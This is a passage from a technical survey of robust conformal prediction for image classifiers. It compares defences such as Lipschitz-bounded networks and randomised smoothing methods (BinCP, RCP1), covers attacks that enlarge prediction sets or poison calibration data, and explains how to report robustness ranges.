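In the worked example, 30% of the scores lie between 0.50 and 0.70, so g is about 1.5. If each extra 1/255 of attack budget raises scores by 0.01, it lowers coverage by about 1.5 percentage points. A defender who tolerates a coverage error of 2 points is then safe if the attack budget is within about 1.3/255 of the calibration budget. Changing the calibration budget shifts this safe range but does not widen it.

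Qian and Xing tested this on a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) and on ResNet-50d, a convolutional network. They calibrated with FGSM at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 or 16/255 and varied the budget of the FGSM attack on the test images. The table shows coverage after calibration at 8/255, with a target of 90% and networks that had no adversarial training:

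| Network and data | Test at 2/255 | Test at 8/255 | Test at 14/255 | Labels per set at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 8.0 of 10 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 96.0% | 91.1% | 86.4% | 70.5 of 100 |
| Transformer, TinyImageNet | 96.5% | 89.8% | 84.1% | 160 of 200 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 89.5% | 86.5% | 7.0 of 10 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 96.8% | 90.7% | 81.2% | 78.3 of 100 |

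Coverage changes as the expansion predicts. The losses at 14/255 seem small only because the prediction sets already contain most of the labels. A set of eight labels chosen at random from ten would contain the true one 80% of the time.

Qian and Xing did not calibrate on clean images, so these coverage losses are also not those of ordinary conformal prediction. Clean calibration would widen the gap between the two budgets and lower the threshold.

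For the CIFAR-10 transformer in the table, coverage stayed between 88% and 92% at test budgets from 4/255 to 10/255. After calibration at 16/255, it stayed within those limits at test budgets from 13/255 to 18/255. Qian and Xing write that this range of test budgets widens as the calibration budget grows, which contradicts their own theorem. Their results for transformers trained at 4/255 give the claim little support. On CIFAR-10 the range grew from six budgets to seven, in steps of 1/255, and on CIFAR-100 it stayed at five.

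They also understate how much a larger calibration budget enlarges the prediction sets. For the CIFAR-100 transformer trained at 4/255, calibrating at 16/255 instead of 8/255 raised coverage under a 14/255 attack from 84.6% to 92.0%, but the average set grew from 17.6 labels to 31.4.

### When the attacker uses a different attack

Even if the defender knows the attack budget, coverage may fail when the attacker uses a stronger method than the one used for calibration. Coverage is safe if the test attack raises each true-label score no more than the calibration attack would have. Qian and Xing used FGSM for training, calibration and testing, so they did not test coverage against a stronger method. BIM reduced the accuracy of Papernot and McDaniel's MNIST network far more than FGSM did at the same budget, so a threshold based on FGSM images may be too low for images altered by BIM.

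A weaker attack can also reduce coverage, sometimes more than a stronger one. Qian and Xing trained one CIFAR-10 transformer on FGSM examples at 16/255 and calibrated it at 8/255. Its coverage was 90.3% at a test budget of 8/255 and 94.1% at 14/255, but only 67.1% at 2/255. The transformer trained at 12/255 had coverage of 70.7% at 2/255 and 92.0% at 14/255.

The expansion predicts the opposite trend because it assumes that a larger attack raises the true label's score. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label, so these networks may have learned to infer the label from the perturbation when they were trained on FGSM examples. If so, a smaller perturbation would make the label harder to infer, and another attack whose perturbation doesn't reveal the label could reduce coverage even at the calibration budget.

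### A coverage bound for every budget

Calibrating on attacked data requires guessing which attack will be used. In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) instead keep the ordinary threshold and calculate how far any attack could reduce coverage.

Their method limits how quickly the score can change. Suppose the network is L-Lipschitz in l2, and the score changes by at most M for each unit of change in the network's output. An attack with budget ε can then raise the score by at most L × M × ε. The bound takes four steps:

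1. Calibrate on clean data in the usual way to get the threshold q.
2. Take m further labelled examples that played no part in training or calibration.
3. For each budget ε, count the examples whose true-label score is at most q − L × M × ε. No attack within the budget can push their true labels out of the set.
4. Reduce the resulting share slightly, using the binomial distribution, to allow for chance in the choice of examples.

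Massena and colleagues use networks with L = 1 and the score 1 − sigmoid(z/T), where z is the label's output and T is a temperature. The steepest slope of this score is 1/(4T), so M = 0.25 when T = 1. An l2 budget of 0.8 can then raise a score by at most 0.20, as in the worked example. If 3,000 of 5,000 examples still pass, the estimated coverage is at least 60%. The correction for a permitted failure probability of 1 in 10,000 lowers the guarantee to about 56%.

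The guarantee holds for all budgets at once, so the defender does not need to choose one in advance. As the budget ε grows, the count in step 3 can only fall, and it can change at most m times, so correcting for these changes covers the whole curve. The guarantee applies to the actual calibration set rather than to an average over possible ones.

Step 2 needs the additional examples because the threshold has already been fitted to the calibration data, so reusing that data would invalidate the estimate. Massena and colleagues found this kind of overfitting error in Gendler and co-authors' earlier bound and in a 2024 paper by Zargarbashi and co-authors.

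The bounds were computed for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, they were also computed with CROWN, a program that calculates limits on a network's outputs. The Lipschitz networks gave less pessimistic bounds than CROWN, but the two methods used different networks, which may explain part of the difference.

The bound depends on the network's Lipschitz constant. For ordinary networks, known estimates of this constant are very loose, so the guaranteed coverage would quickly fall to zero as the attack budget grows. Massena and colleagues therefore use networks built to have a small constant, and their calculations cover only l2 attacks. The theorem also requires the score to change continuously with the input, so it does not apply to DkNN, whose score changes in steps.

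The same Lipschitz limits can also be used to enlarge the prediction sets enough to guarantee 90% coverage under attack, but the bound described here applies to the original sets.

### OPSA: an attack on set size

Bao and colleagues designed an attack that aims to make prediction sets as large as possible. The attacker does not know the defender's threshold, so the Optimal Size Attack (OPSA) compares every label's output with that of the true label. It looks for the altered image that maximises

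Σ σ((f_k − f_y)/T),

where f_k is the network's output for label k, f_y is its output for the true label y, and σ is the sigmoid function. When T is small, the sum roughly counts the labels that score higher than the true one. Any set that contains the true label must contain all of those too.

Suppose T = 1, the true label's output is 2, and three other labels have outputs of 3, 1 and −1. The sum is 1.55, including 0.5 for the true label. If an attack changes the true label's output to 1.5 and the others to 2.5, 1.4 and 1.2, the sum rises to 2.13. The true label still ranks second, but two wrong labels are now close behind it. OPSA searches for the altered image the same way PGD does.

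The matching defence, OPSA-AT, trains the network on OPSA examples. It splits each batch of training images in two, uses one part to set a threshold, and trains on the other. The training aims to keep the true label above the threshold and as many wrong labels as possible below it.

Bao and colleagues attacked both the calibration and the test images, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Coverage therefore stayed close to its target of 90%. Under OPSA it was between 89.1% and 90.5% on CIFAR-10, and between 89.2% and 90.8% on CIFAR-100. The damage appears in the size of the sets. The table shows the average number of labels per set on CIFAR-10, where TRADES, MART and BETA-AT are variants of adversarial training:

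| Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.00 | 6.61 | 7.07 | 5.77 | 7.29 |
| PGD | 4.15 | 4.43 | 4.47 | 4.16 | 4.50 |
| TRADES | 1.51 | 3.59 | 3.97 | 2.66 | 4.02 |
| MART | 1.29 | 4.61 | 5.19 | 3.95 | 5.40 |
| BETA-AT | 7.06 | 3.20 | 6.84 | 7.71 | 7.34 |
| OPSA-AT | 1.24 | 2.50 | 3.24 | 2.36 | 3.11 |

OPSA usually produced the largest sets. On both datasets, they were only 1% to 7% larger than those of 40-step PGD, except against OPSA-AT, where PGD did slightly better. AutoAttack, which targets accuracy, was often much less effective at enlarging sets. An attack can change the top label without adding many other labels to the set.

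On CIFAR-10, OPSA-AT had the smallest prediction sets under every attack. The evidence for it on CIFAR-100 is weaker. Under the OPSA attack, prediction sets had 32.1 labels for OPSA-AT and 32.3 for TRADES, but under ten-step PGD they had 33.9 labels for OPSA-AT. TRADES was slightly better when judged by the worst attack tested.

Average coverage can also be normal when coverage is poor for sets of some sizes. Bao and colleagues grouped the sets by size and measured the largest gap between any group's coverage and 90%. For BETA-AT on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, average coverage was 91.4%, but the largest gap was 90 percentage points, so the sets in at least one group never contained the true label. That group may have been small.

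### Does adversarial training shrink prediction sets?

Qian and Xing conclude that adversarial training makes prediction sets smaller. Their theoretical argument assumes that all wrong labels share the remaining softmax probability at random, with none favoured. If there are K labels, the true label has probability p, and a label needs a probability of at least t to enter the set, the expected number of wrong labels in the set is

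(K − 1) × (1 − t/(1 − p))^(K − 2).

With ten labels, the set contains an average of 2.6 wrong labels when p = 0.3 and t = 0.1, and 0.15 when p = 0.5 and t = 0.2. Adversarial training should make sets smaller if it raises the true label's probability under attack, which also allows a higher t. Qian and Xing reverse two of the inequalities in this argument, but the errors cancel.

The argument is based on the assumption that adversarial training improves the probabilities, so it cannot show that adversarial training always does so. Real networks also give some wrong labels, such as those of similar animals, higher probabilities than others.

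Their measurements give a mixed picture. The table shows the average number of labels per set when the calibration and test budgets are both 8/255:

| Network and data | No adversarial training | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 8.0 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 70.5 | 17.1 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Transformer, TinyImageNet | 160 | 137 | 178 | 133 |
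| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 7.0 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 78.3 | 52.9 | 49.1 | 50.4 |

On TinyImageNet, training at 8/255 made the prediction sets larger. Even the smallest sets on this dataset contained two thirds of the 200 labels. Qian and Xing still count it among the datasets that support their conclusion.

Work by Liu and co-authors (2024) suggests that ordinary adversarial training does not solve the size problem. According to Bao and colleagues, Liu's group modified it specifically to make conformal prediction more efficient. Their method, AT-UR, reduces the entropy of the network's outputs, so the probability is spread less evenly over the labels. Qian and Xing attribute their smaller sets to higher entropy, but their formula fits the approach of Liu and co-authors better, because a higher probability for the true label usually means lower entropy.

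The findings are compatible if the effect depends on the training method and the attack. Every network in Bao and colleagues' experiments had some form of adversarial training, yet the average prediction set for clean CIFAR-10 images ranged from 1.24 to 7.06 labels. The comparison did not include a network without adversarial training, so it does not show whether each method made the sets larger or smaller.

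Qian and Xing's largest reductions in set size are also their least reliable results. They come from transformers trained and tested with FGSM, and some of these networks had higher coverage under larger attacks, which should lower it. An FGSM test can also greatly understate how large the sets become under another attack. BETA-AT's CIFAR-10 sets contained 3.2 labels under FGSM but 7.3 under OPSA, and its CIFAR-100 sets contained 25.7 under FGSM but 75.3 under OPSA. The ResNet results are more credible because coverage fell as the attack grew. For these networks, adversarial training at 4/255 reduced set size by about a third, and training at larger budgets made little further difference.

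## Prediction sets with guaranteed worst-case coverage

An attack lowers coverage by pushing the true label's score above a threshold that was set on clean data. If a defender can prove that no change within the attacker's budget raises a score by more than M, raising the threshold by M restores the coverage. Researchers call this approach robust conformal prediction. A small M is difficult to find, but a large M raises the threshold so much that the prediction sets include many wrong labels.

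### Raising the threshold by M

Let q be the ordinary threshold for coverage of 1 − α, and let r be the attacker's budget. Take a clean test input x with true label y, and suppose that s(x′, y) ≤ s(x, y) + M for every x′ within r of x. The proof has three steps:

1. By the coverage theorem, s(x, y) ≤ q with probability at least 1 − α.
2. Whenever this holds, s(x′, y) ≤ q + M for every x′ within the budget.
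3. The set of all labels with a score of at most q + M therefore contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, whichever x′ the attacker chooses.

The guarantee is

P(true label is in the set at every x′ within r of x) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the model, the threshold and the clean input. But like ordinary coverage, it is an average over calibration sets and test inputs, and it applies to only one norm and one perturbation budget.

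*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies the same principle to machine controllers, with a change of controller in place of the attack. It also gives a version that holds for a single calibration set, with probability 1 − δ over the draw of that set. This version replaces α with α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) before choosing the threshold. With 1,000 calibration examples, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the threshold moves from the 901st score to the 939th, and the method then adds M to it.

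An attacker may also try to enlarge the set. If an attack can lower a wrong label's score by at most M, that label enters the set only if its clean score is at most q + 2M. When M is proportional to the budget, the sets under attack are therefore no larger than those the same method would produce on clean inputs if built for twice the budget.

A simple example uses nearest neighbours on raw pixels. The score is the distance from x to the nearest training example with label y, minus the distance to the nearest example with any other label. An attack with an l2 budget of r changes each distance by at most r, so M = 2r. On a network's features, M becomes 2Lr, and Sitawarin and Wagner's measurements imply that L was at least 26 for their ordinary MNIST network. The DkNN score is harder to bound because it counts neighbours, and a tiny change to the image may replace many of them.

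M is zero if the score uses only features that the attacker cannot change. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) takes this approach to detecting attacks on computer networks and claims that its coverage guarantee is exact. But the method identifies these features from data, so the guarantee depends on identifying them correctly.

For most networks, the largest possible rise in the score differs from image to image. A defender can then calculate worst-case scores for the calibration images and set the threshold from those. These scores are exchangeable with the test image's worst-case score, which is at least as high as its score under attack. Alternatively, the defender can keep the ordinary threshold and calculate, for each label of a new image, the lowest score that the clean original could have had. The first method does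 the heavy computation in advance, while the second repeats it for every new image.

### Randomised smoothing

A neural network's output can change sharply after a small change to the image, but its average output over many noisy copies of the image changes slowly. Randomised smoothing therefore adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the network on the result, and averages the outputs over the noise.

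Suppose the network gives a certain answer on a share p of all noisy copies of x. If an attacker moves x by an l2 distance of at most r, the share of copies with that answer is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The share is at most the same expression with a plus sign. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski explain that the bound comes from a search for the worst possible network, so it holds for every network.

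The worst network has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's move. If the network gives the answer on one side of the boundary with probability p, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The attacker moves the image a distance r straight towards the boundary, which reduces the distance to σΦ⁻¹(p) − r. Dividing by σ and applying Φ gives the formula.

For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28. If r is half of σ, the lower bound is Φ(0.78) = 0.78, so most noisy copies still give the answer. If r is twice σ, the bound is Φ(−0.72) = 0.24.

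More noise gives a better bound but makes the image harder to recognise. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical l2 length of about 28, far more than the attack, so the network has to learn from images with similar noise. With σ = 0.25 and an l2 budget of 0.06, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's method produced sets averaging 1.8 labels when the network was trained with the same noise and 4.9 when it was trained with σ = 0.12.

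### RSCP and its missing correction

Gendler and co-authors (2022) introduced the first of these methods, randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP). It takes a score between 0 and 1, averages it over the noise, and applies Φ⁻¹. An attack can raise the result by at most r/σ, as Massena and colleagues explain, so M = r/σ.

Suppose the ordinary threshold on the average score is 0.70, which becomes 0.52 after the transformation. With r/σ = 0.5, the new threshold is 1.02, or 0.85 on the original scale. With r/σ = 2, the threshold on the original scale is 0.994. If the score is 1 minus the softmax output, the prediction set at that threshold includes every label with an average softmax output of at least 0.6%.

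RSCP's guarantee requires the exact average over all possible noise, but a computer can only estimate it from a finite number of noisy copies. Gendler and co-authors did not correct for the sampling error, so their guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many copies. Yan and co-authors (2024) added a margin of error to every estimate and accounted for the chance that a margin is too small. According to Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, the corrected method returned every label.

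For example, suppose there are 200 calibration images and ten labels, and a total failure probability of 1% is shared equally among the 210 estimates. With 2,000 noisy copies, Hoeffding's inequality (a general bound on the error of an average) gives a margin of 0.05. If the ordinary threshold is 0.90, an attack with r/σ = 0.5 raises it to 0.963. A wrong label is then excluded only if its measured score is above 1.01, which is impossible.

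Yan and co-authors made the sets smaller by training the network to produce small sets and by changing the score. They rank each original score among the scores of some extra labelled examples, then pass the rank through a sigmoid. With the settings Zargarbashi and Bojchevski used to test the new score, the sigmoid is so steep that most scores are close to 0 or 1.

CAS (Zargarbashi et al., 2024) gives a tighter bound than RSCP from the same noisy copies by using the whole distribution of scores instead of only their average. Suppose a label's average score is 0.30 and r/σ = 0.5. Based on the average alone, an attack could raise it to as much as 0.49, because the score might be 1 on 30% of the noisy copies and 0 on the rest. But if every noisy copy scores between 0.25 and 0.35, the average cannot rise above 0.35.

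CAS still needs many noisy copies of each image. On ImageNet, with 2,000 copies per image and 90% coverage, its prediction sets contained all 1,000 labels once it included the correction for sampling error.

### BinCP: one certificate for every image

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's method, BinCP, reduces each noisy score to a yes or no. It works as follows:

1. Fix a share p. In most of their experiments, p is 0.6.
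2. Find the lowest score limit τ such that, for enough calibration images, the true label scores at most τ on at least a share p of the noisy copies. With 200 images and 90% coverage, "enough" means 181.
3. Calculate the lowest share to which an attack could reduce p, which is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).
4. For a new image, include every label that scores at most τ on at least this lower share of the noisy copies.

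Steps 1 and 2 alone give ordinary coverage on clean images. Step 3 uses the same p for all images, so it needs only one calculation. CAS needs a separate certificate for every calibration image, every test image, or both.

For p = 0.6, the required share falls to 0.40 when r/σ = 0.5, to 0.23 when r/σ = 1 and to 0.04 when r/σ = 2. Suppose that for a new digit image, the label 3 passes the limit τ on 92% of the noisy copies, the label 8 on 45% and the label 5 on 25%. The clean set contains only 3. The robust set contains 3 and 8 when r/σ = 0.5, and 3, 8 and 5 when r/σ = 1.

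BinCP also has to correct for sampling error, but the error in a proportion of yes-or-no results can be bounded more tightly than the error in an average score. For m noisy copies and 95% confidence, the margin is at most about 0.82/√m, compared with 1.22/√m from Hoeffding's inequality, and it is smaller when the proportion is close to 0 or 1. On CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.25 and an l2 budget of 0.5, BinCP returned 3.5 labels on average, compared with 7.8 for CAS. BinCP can produce small sets with about 150 noisy copies.

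The Gaussian version covers l1 as well as l2 attacks of the same size, where the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute pixel changes. For l1 attacks, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski also use a kind of uniform noise that lets them calculate the share exactly, without a correction. This version gave considerably smaller sets.

### RCP1: one noisy copy

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, reduced the number of noisy copies to one. Their method, RCP1, adds noise once to each calibration image and once to the test image, then runs ordinary conformal prediction at a higher coverage level.

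Independent noise leaves the examples exchangeable, so the ordinary theorem still applies to clean images. For one image and one threshold, let β be the probability, over the noise in that image, that the set contains the true label. An attack can reduce β to no less than

c(β) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ).

The average of β is at least the chosen coverage level. Because the curve c bends upwards, the average of c(β) is at least c of the average β. Worst-case coverage is therefore at least c(chosen level). To guarantee 1 − α under attack, the defender calibrates at

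Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + r/σ).

For 90% coverage and r/σ = 0.5, this is 96.3%.

RCP1's guarantee is weaker than BinCP's in one respect. Apart from sampling error, BinCP's robust set contains the true label whenever its clean set would have contained it. RCP1 guarantees this only on average over the noise. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can break RCP1's coverage, so the defender must draw new noise after receiving each image.

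Drawing new noise for each submission is a problem if the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. If the set for an altered image contains the true label with probability 0.9, the label will be missing from at least one of 20 submissions with probability 0.88. RCP1's sets also vary more between runs than BinCP's.

With a large vision transformer and a second network that removes noise, using one noisy copy of each image instead of 128 cuts the estimated time to process 1,000 ImageNet images from 71 minutes to 33 seconds.

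### Bounds without noise

Network verification computes bounds on how far a network's outputs can move when the input is perturbed within the budget. Jeary and co-authors (2024) used such bounds to build robust prediction sets, with one version that computes the bounds at calibration time and another that computes them at test time. The bounds are deterministic and have no sampling error, but computing them requires the network's weights. Exact bounds usually take too much computation, and approximate ones become loose on large networks.

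Massena and colleagues instead calculate M from the Lipschitz limits used in their coverage bound. Since M is the same for every image, adjusting the threshold at calibration time gives the same prediction sets as adjusting scores at test time. The calculation adds almost no compute to ordinary conformal prediction.

The paper's choice of score makes M larger than necessary. The score applies a sigmoid to the label's output z, and the calculation of M uses the sigmoid's steepest slope everywhere. Using −z as the score would give M = r, because each output of the networks changes by at most r. This score ranks the examples in the same order, and its robust sets are never larger, because the sigmoid reaches its steepest slope at only one point.

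On ImageNet, with an l2 budget of 0.02, their method returned an average of 111 labels out of 1,000 and took 0.012 seconds per image. CAS, with 1,024 noisy copies, returned all 1,000 labels and took 7.9 seconds. The two methods used different networks, and CAS is particularly sensitive to a small number of copies.

The evidence conflicts on which approach gives smaller sets. Massena and colleagues report smaller sets than verification and smoothing methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Zargarbashi and colleagues report that RCP1 gives smaller sets than both Lipschitz networks and verification on CIFAR-10 at similarly small budgets. But they ran RCP1 on a vision transformer with 97.9% accuracy, pretrained on ImageNet, while the other methods need special or smaller networks, so some of the difference may come from the networks. Being able to use a better network is still an advantage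 of smoothing for someone choosing a complete system.

### Set sizes compared

The table shows average set sizes for a target of 90% coverage. Rows with the same letter come from the same experiment and are comparable. The CIFAR-10 rows all use σ = 0.5 and the same type of network, so A and B can also be roughly compared. The BinCP figures in group A combine RCP1's set sizes with the differences its paper reports.

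| Group | Method | Dataset | l2 budget | Noisy copies | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | RCP1 | CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 1 | 3.7 of 10 |
| A | BinCP | CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 100 | 4.2 of 10 |
| A | BinCP | CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 200 | 3.5 of 10 |
| A | RCP1 | CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 1 | 5.3 of 10 |
| A | BinCP | CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 100 | 5.1 of 10 |
| A | BinCP | CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 200 | 4.4 of 10 |
| B | BinCP | CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 2,000 | 2.8 of 10 |
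| B | CAS (2024) | CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 2,000 | 3.3 of 10 |
| B | BinCP | CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 2,000 | 3.5 of 10 |
| B | CAS (2024) | CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 2,000 | 4.2 of 10 |
| C | Lipschitz network | ImageNet | 0.02 | none | 111 of 1,000 |
| C | CAS (2024) | ImageNet | 0.02 | 1,024 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| D | RCP1 | ImageNet | 0.25 | 1 | 34 of 1,000 |
| D | RCP1 | ImageNet | 0.50 | 1 | 98 of 1,000 |

The claim that one noisy copy matches about 100 depends on the settings. With σ = 0.25 and a budget of 0.25, BinCP with 70 copies already had slightly smaller sets than RCP1. With 100 copies, BinCP's sets contained 0.7 fewer labels on average than RCP1's.

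The earlier bound for doubled budgets also applies to BinCP. In group B, BinCP's sets for a budget of 0.50 averaged 3.5 labels on clean inputs. An attack with a budget of 0.25 therefore cannot raise the average size of BinCP's sets for that budget above about 3.5 labels, apart from sampling error.

All these budgets are small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an l2 budget of 0.02 is enough to change only 26 values in an 8-bit image by one step (1/255) each. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 0.25 is enough to change every value by slightly more than one step. Even so, Sitawarin and Wagner fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an average l2 change of 0.21.

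None of the guarantees in the table covers the l-infinity budget of 8/255 that Bao and colleagues used in their attacks. A change of 8/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an l2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the largest budget in the table.

### When the sets contain every label

Set sizes grow slowly at first and then jump to the full list of labels. The next table shows BinCP's average set size on CIFAR-10 at 90% coverage. The score for a candidate label is the sum of the softmax outputs of all labels ranked above it, plus a random part of its own. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski use 2,000 noisy copies by default.

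| l2 budget | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.37 | 10 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 10 | 4.6 |

The correction for sampling error can explain the jump. If a label never passes the limit τ in 2,000 noisy copies, the true share of copies in which it would pass may still be slightly above zero. With 200 calibration images, ten labels and a total failure probability of 1%, BinCP has to allow for a share of up to 0.5%. When σ = 0.12, a label needs a share of about 2.6% to enter the set at a budget of 0.25, but only about 0.2% at a budget of 0.37. Because 0.5% is above that second threshold, even a label that never passes enters the set at the larger budget.

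With more noisy copies, the jump would occur at a larger budget. With σ = 0.25 and a budget of 0.75, about 5,000 copies would be just enough to exclude a label that never passes. More noise also helps, but it enlarges the sets at small budgets, from 1.5 labels to 2.5 at a budget of 0.06.

RCP1 has no sampling correction, so its limit comes from the number of calibration images. These are the levels it needs for 90% coverage under attack:

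| r/σ | Coverage level for calibration | Calibration examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 26 |
| 1.0 | 98.9% | 88 |
| 1.5 | 99.7% | about 370 |
| 2.0 | 99.95% | about 1,940 |

With too few calibration examples, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every label. The CIFAR-10 experiments on RCP1 used about 205 calibration images. With σ = 0.5 and a coverage target of 90%, the average set had 5.3 labels at a budget of 0.50 and all ten at 0.75, where 205 images were too few for a finite threshold. An 85% target requires only about 180 images at a budget of 0.75, so the threshold was finite and the average set had 6.3 labels.

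Zargarbashi and colleagues write that the size of the calibration set does not affect final performance, but their results suggest that it does at large budgets, where a few hundred more examples would have given a finite threshold. The prediction sets might still have been large, because that threshold would depend on the few worst scores among the calibration images.

On ImageNet, RCP1's average set grew from 34 labels at a budget of 0.25 to 98 at 0.50 and 275 at 0.75. At a budget of 1.0 it contained all 1,000 labels, so coverage was 100% and met the guarantee, but the set gave the user no information about the image.

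### Acting on a set of labels

The guarantee is that the true label is in the set. A system that picks the most likely label from the set has no guarantee that this label is correct, and an attacker may have changed which label ranks first.

The system could act only when the set contains a single label and pass other cases to a person. At most a share α of all sets miss the true label, so if a share S have one label, correct single-label sets make up at least S − α of all sets. With RCP1 on ImageNet, 8.2% of the sets had one label at a budget of 0.25. A 90% coverage guarantee allows 10% of sets to miss the true label, so these single-label sets could all be wrong. Zargarbashi and colleagues measured that small sets contained the true label more than 90% of the time, but the guarantee does not ensure this.

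A prediction set can be more useful when several labels call for the same action. If a vehicle should stop for both pedestrians and cyclists, it doesn't need to distinguish between them. If the system acts only when one action suits every label in the set, it takes the wrong action for the true label on at most a fraction α of all inputs.

A related method marks the parts of a street scene that might contain an object of a given class and limits the average share of the object's pixels left unmarked. Zargarbashi and colleagues extended RCP1 to this task and tested it with an l2 budget of 0.06. Pedestrians occupied only 1.6% of the image, but the area marked for them grew from 18.9% without protection to 25.2% with it, so a vehicle that avoided the whole marked area would have to avoid a quarter of the scene.

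For systems that need one label, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, propose a test called ProxC that requires little computation. It approves or rejects a prediction, for instance by checking whether the network's highest softmax output exceeds a limit. The defender chooses the limit so that, for less than a fraction α of all inputs, an attack has changed the prediction and the test still approves it.

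The calibration uses the same noise bound as RCP1. For α = 5%, an l2 budget of 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the simplest version allows an estimated error rate of at most 2.7% on clean images, because an attack could raise that rate to 5%. The calibration images need no labels, since the test checks only whether the prediction has changed.

On ImageNet, ordinary randomised smoothing certified 70.1% of predictions with 2,000 runs of the network per image. ProxC approved 56.1% with 51 runs, 50 of which were used to choose the label. When the system ran the full certificate on every image that ProxC rejected, it approved 72.4% with an average of 829 runs per image.

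Ordinary smoothing's guarantee holds for each image separately, apart from sampling error, while ProxC's holds on average over all images. If ProxC approves 56.1% of inputs and the false-approval rate is 5%, an attack has changed about 9% of the predictions it approves. An approved prediction may also be stable but wrong. Ordinary smoothing certified a correct label for 56.1% of the test images and a wrong label for another 14%.

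### Tampering with the calibration data

All the guarantees above assume that the attacker alters only test inputs. Altering the calibration data, known as poisoning, can change the threshold. Zargarbashi and co-authors' 2024 work on CAS also covers poisoning.

With 200 calibration examples and 90% coverage, the ordinary threshold is the 181st lowest score. If an attacker replaces 10 scores above the threshold with very low ones, the false scores take the first 10 places, and the score that was 171st becomes the 181st. Guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 171/201, or about 85%.

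A defender who expects at most k altered examples can use the score k places higher, here the 191st for k = 10. This works only up to k = 19. For k = 20, the defender would need a 201st score, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every label.

An attacker who wants to make the sets useless can raise scores instead. Giving 20 of the 200 examples the highest possible score makes that score the threshold, so every set contains every label.

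If the attacker can perturb the calibration images only within the budget, the threshold falls by at most M. The defender can then add M to the threshold for the calibration images and another M for the test image, which enlarges the prediction sets as much as doubling M would.

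## How to measure the limits of these defences

A successful attack proves that a defence can fail on an image, but a failed attack proves much less, because a better one may succeed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes this as an asymmetry, because an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper estimate of robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower one.

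### Reporting a range

A tester who has both an attack and a certificate can record two numbers for each test image: the largest change that the certificate rules out and the smallest change that fooled the classifier. Suppose five images give these results:

| Image | Certificate covers changes up to | Smallest successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mislabelled without an attack) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
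| 3 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

At a budget of 1, the certificate covers two of the five images and three survive the attack, so robust accuracy on this sample is between 40% and 60%. The range is 60% to 80% at a budget of 0.5 and 0% to 20% at a budget of 2. A single table gives the range at every budget.

This requires an attack that looks for the smallest change. PGD looks for any adversarial example within a fixed budget, so the tester has to run it again for each budget. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, designed FAB to cover all budgets in one run. FAB treats the boundary between the true label c and a wrong label l as flat near the current image. In l2, the distance to that flat boundary is

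|f_l − f_c| / |∇f_l − ∇f_c|,

where f_l and f_c are the network's outputs for the two labels and ∇ marks their gradients. The attack steps towards the nearest such boundary while staying close to the original image. Whenever the label changes, it moves a tenth of the way back to the original and continues.

FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's prediction, but it cannot attack a neighbour vote directly because the gradients it uses are zero almost everywhere. Sitawarin and Wagner's 2020 attack searches for the smallest such perturbation against kNN.

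To summarise several attacks fairly, a tester counts an image as lost if any of them succeeds on it. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1 to 50 out of 100 and another on images 41 to 90. Each alone leaves 50% accuracy, but together they leave 10%.

Testers also need to report the attack's success rate with the mean change, because a mean that leaves out failures leaves out the images that were hardest to attack. In Sitawarin and Wagner's comparison, the older attack failed on 3% to 6% of images for three of the models. The median avoids this problem if the attack succeeds on more than half of the images, because testers can count each failure as an infinitely large change.

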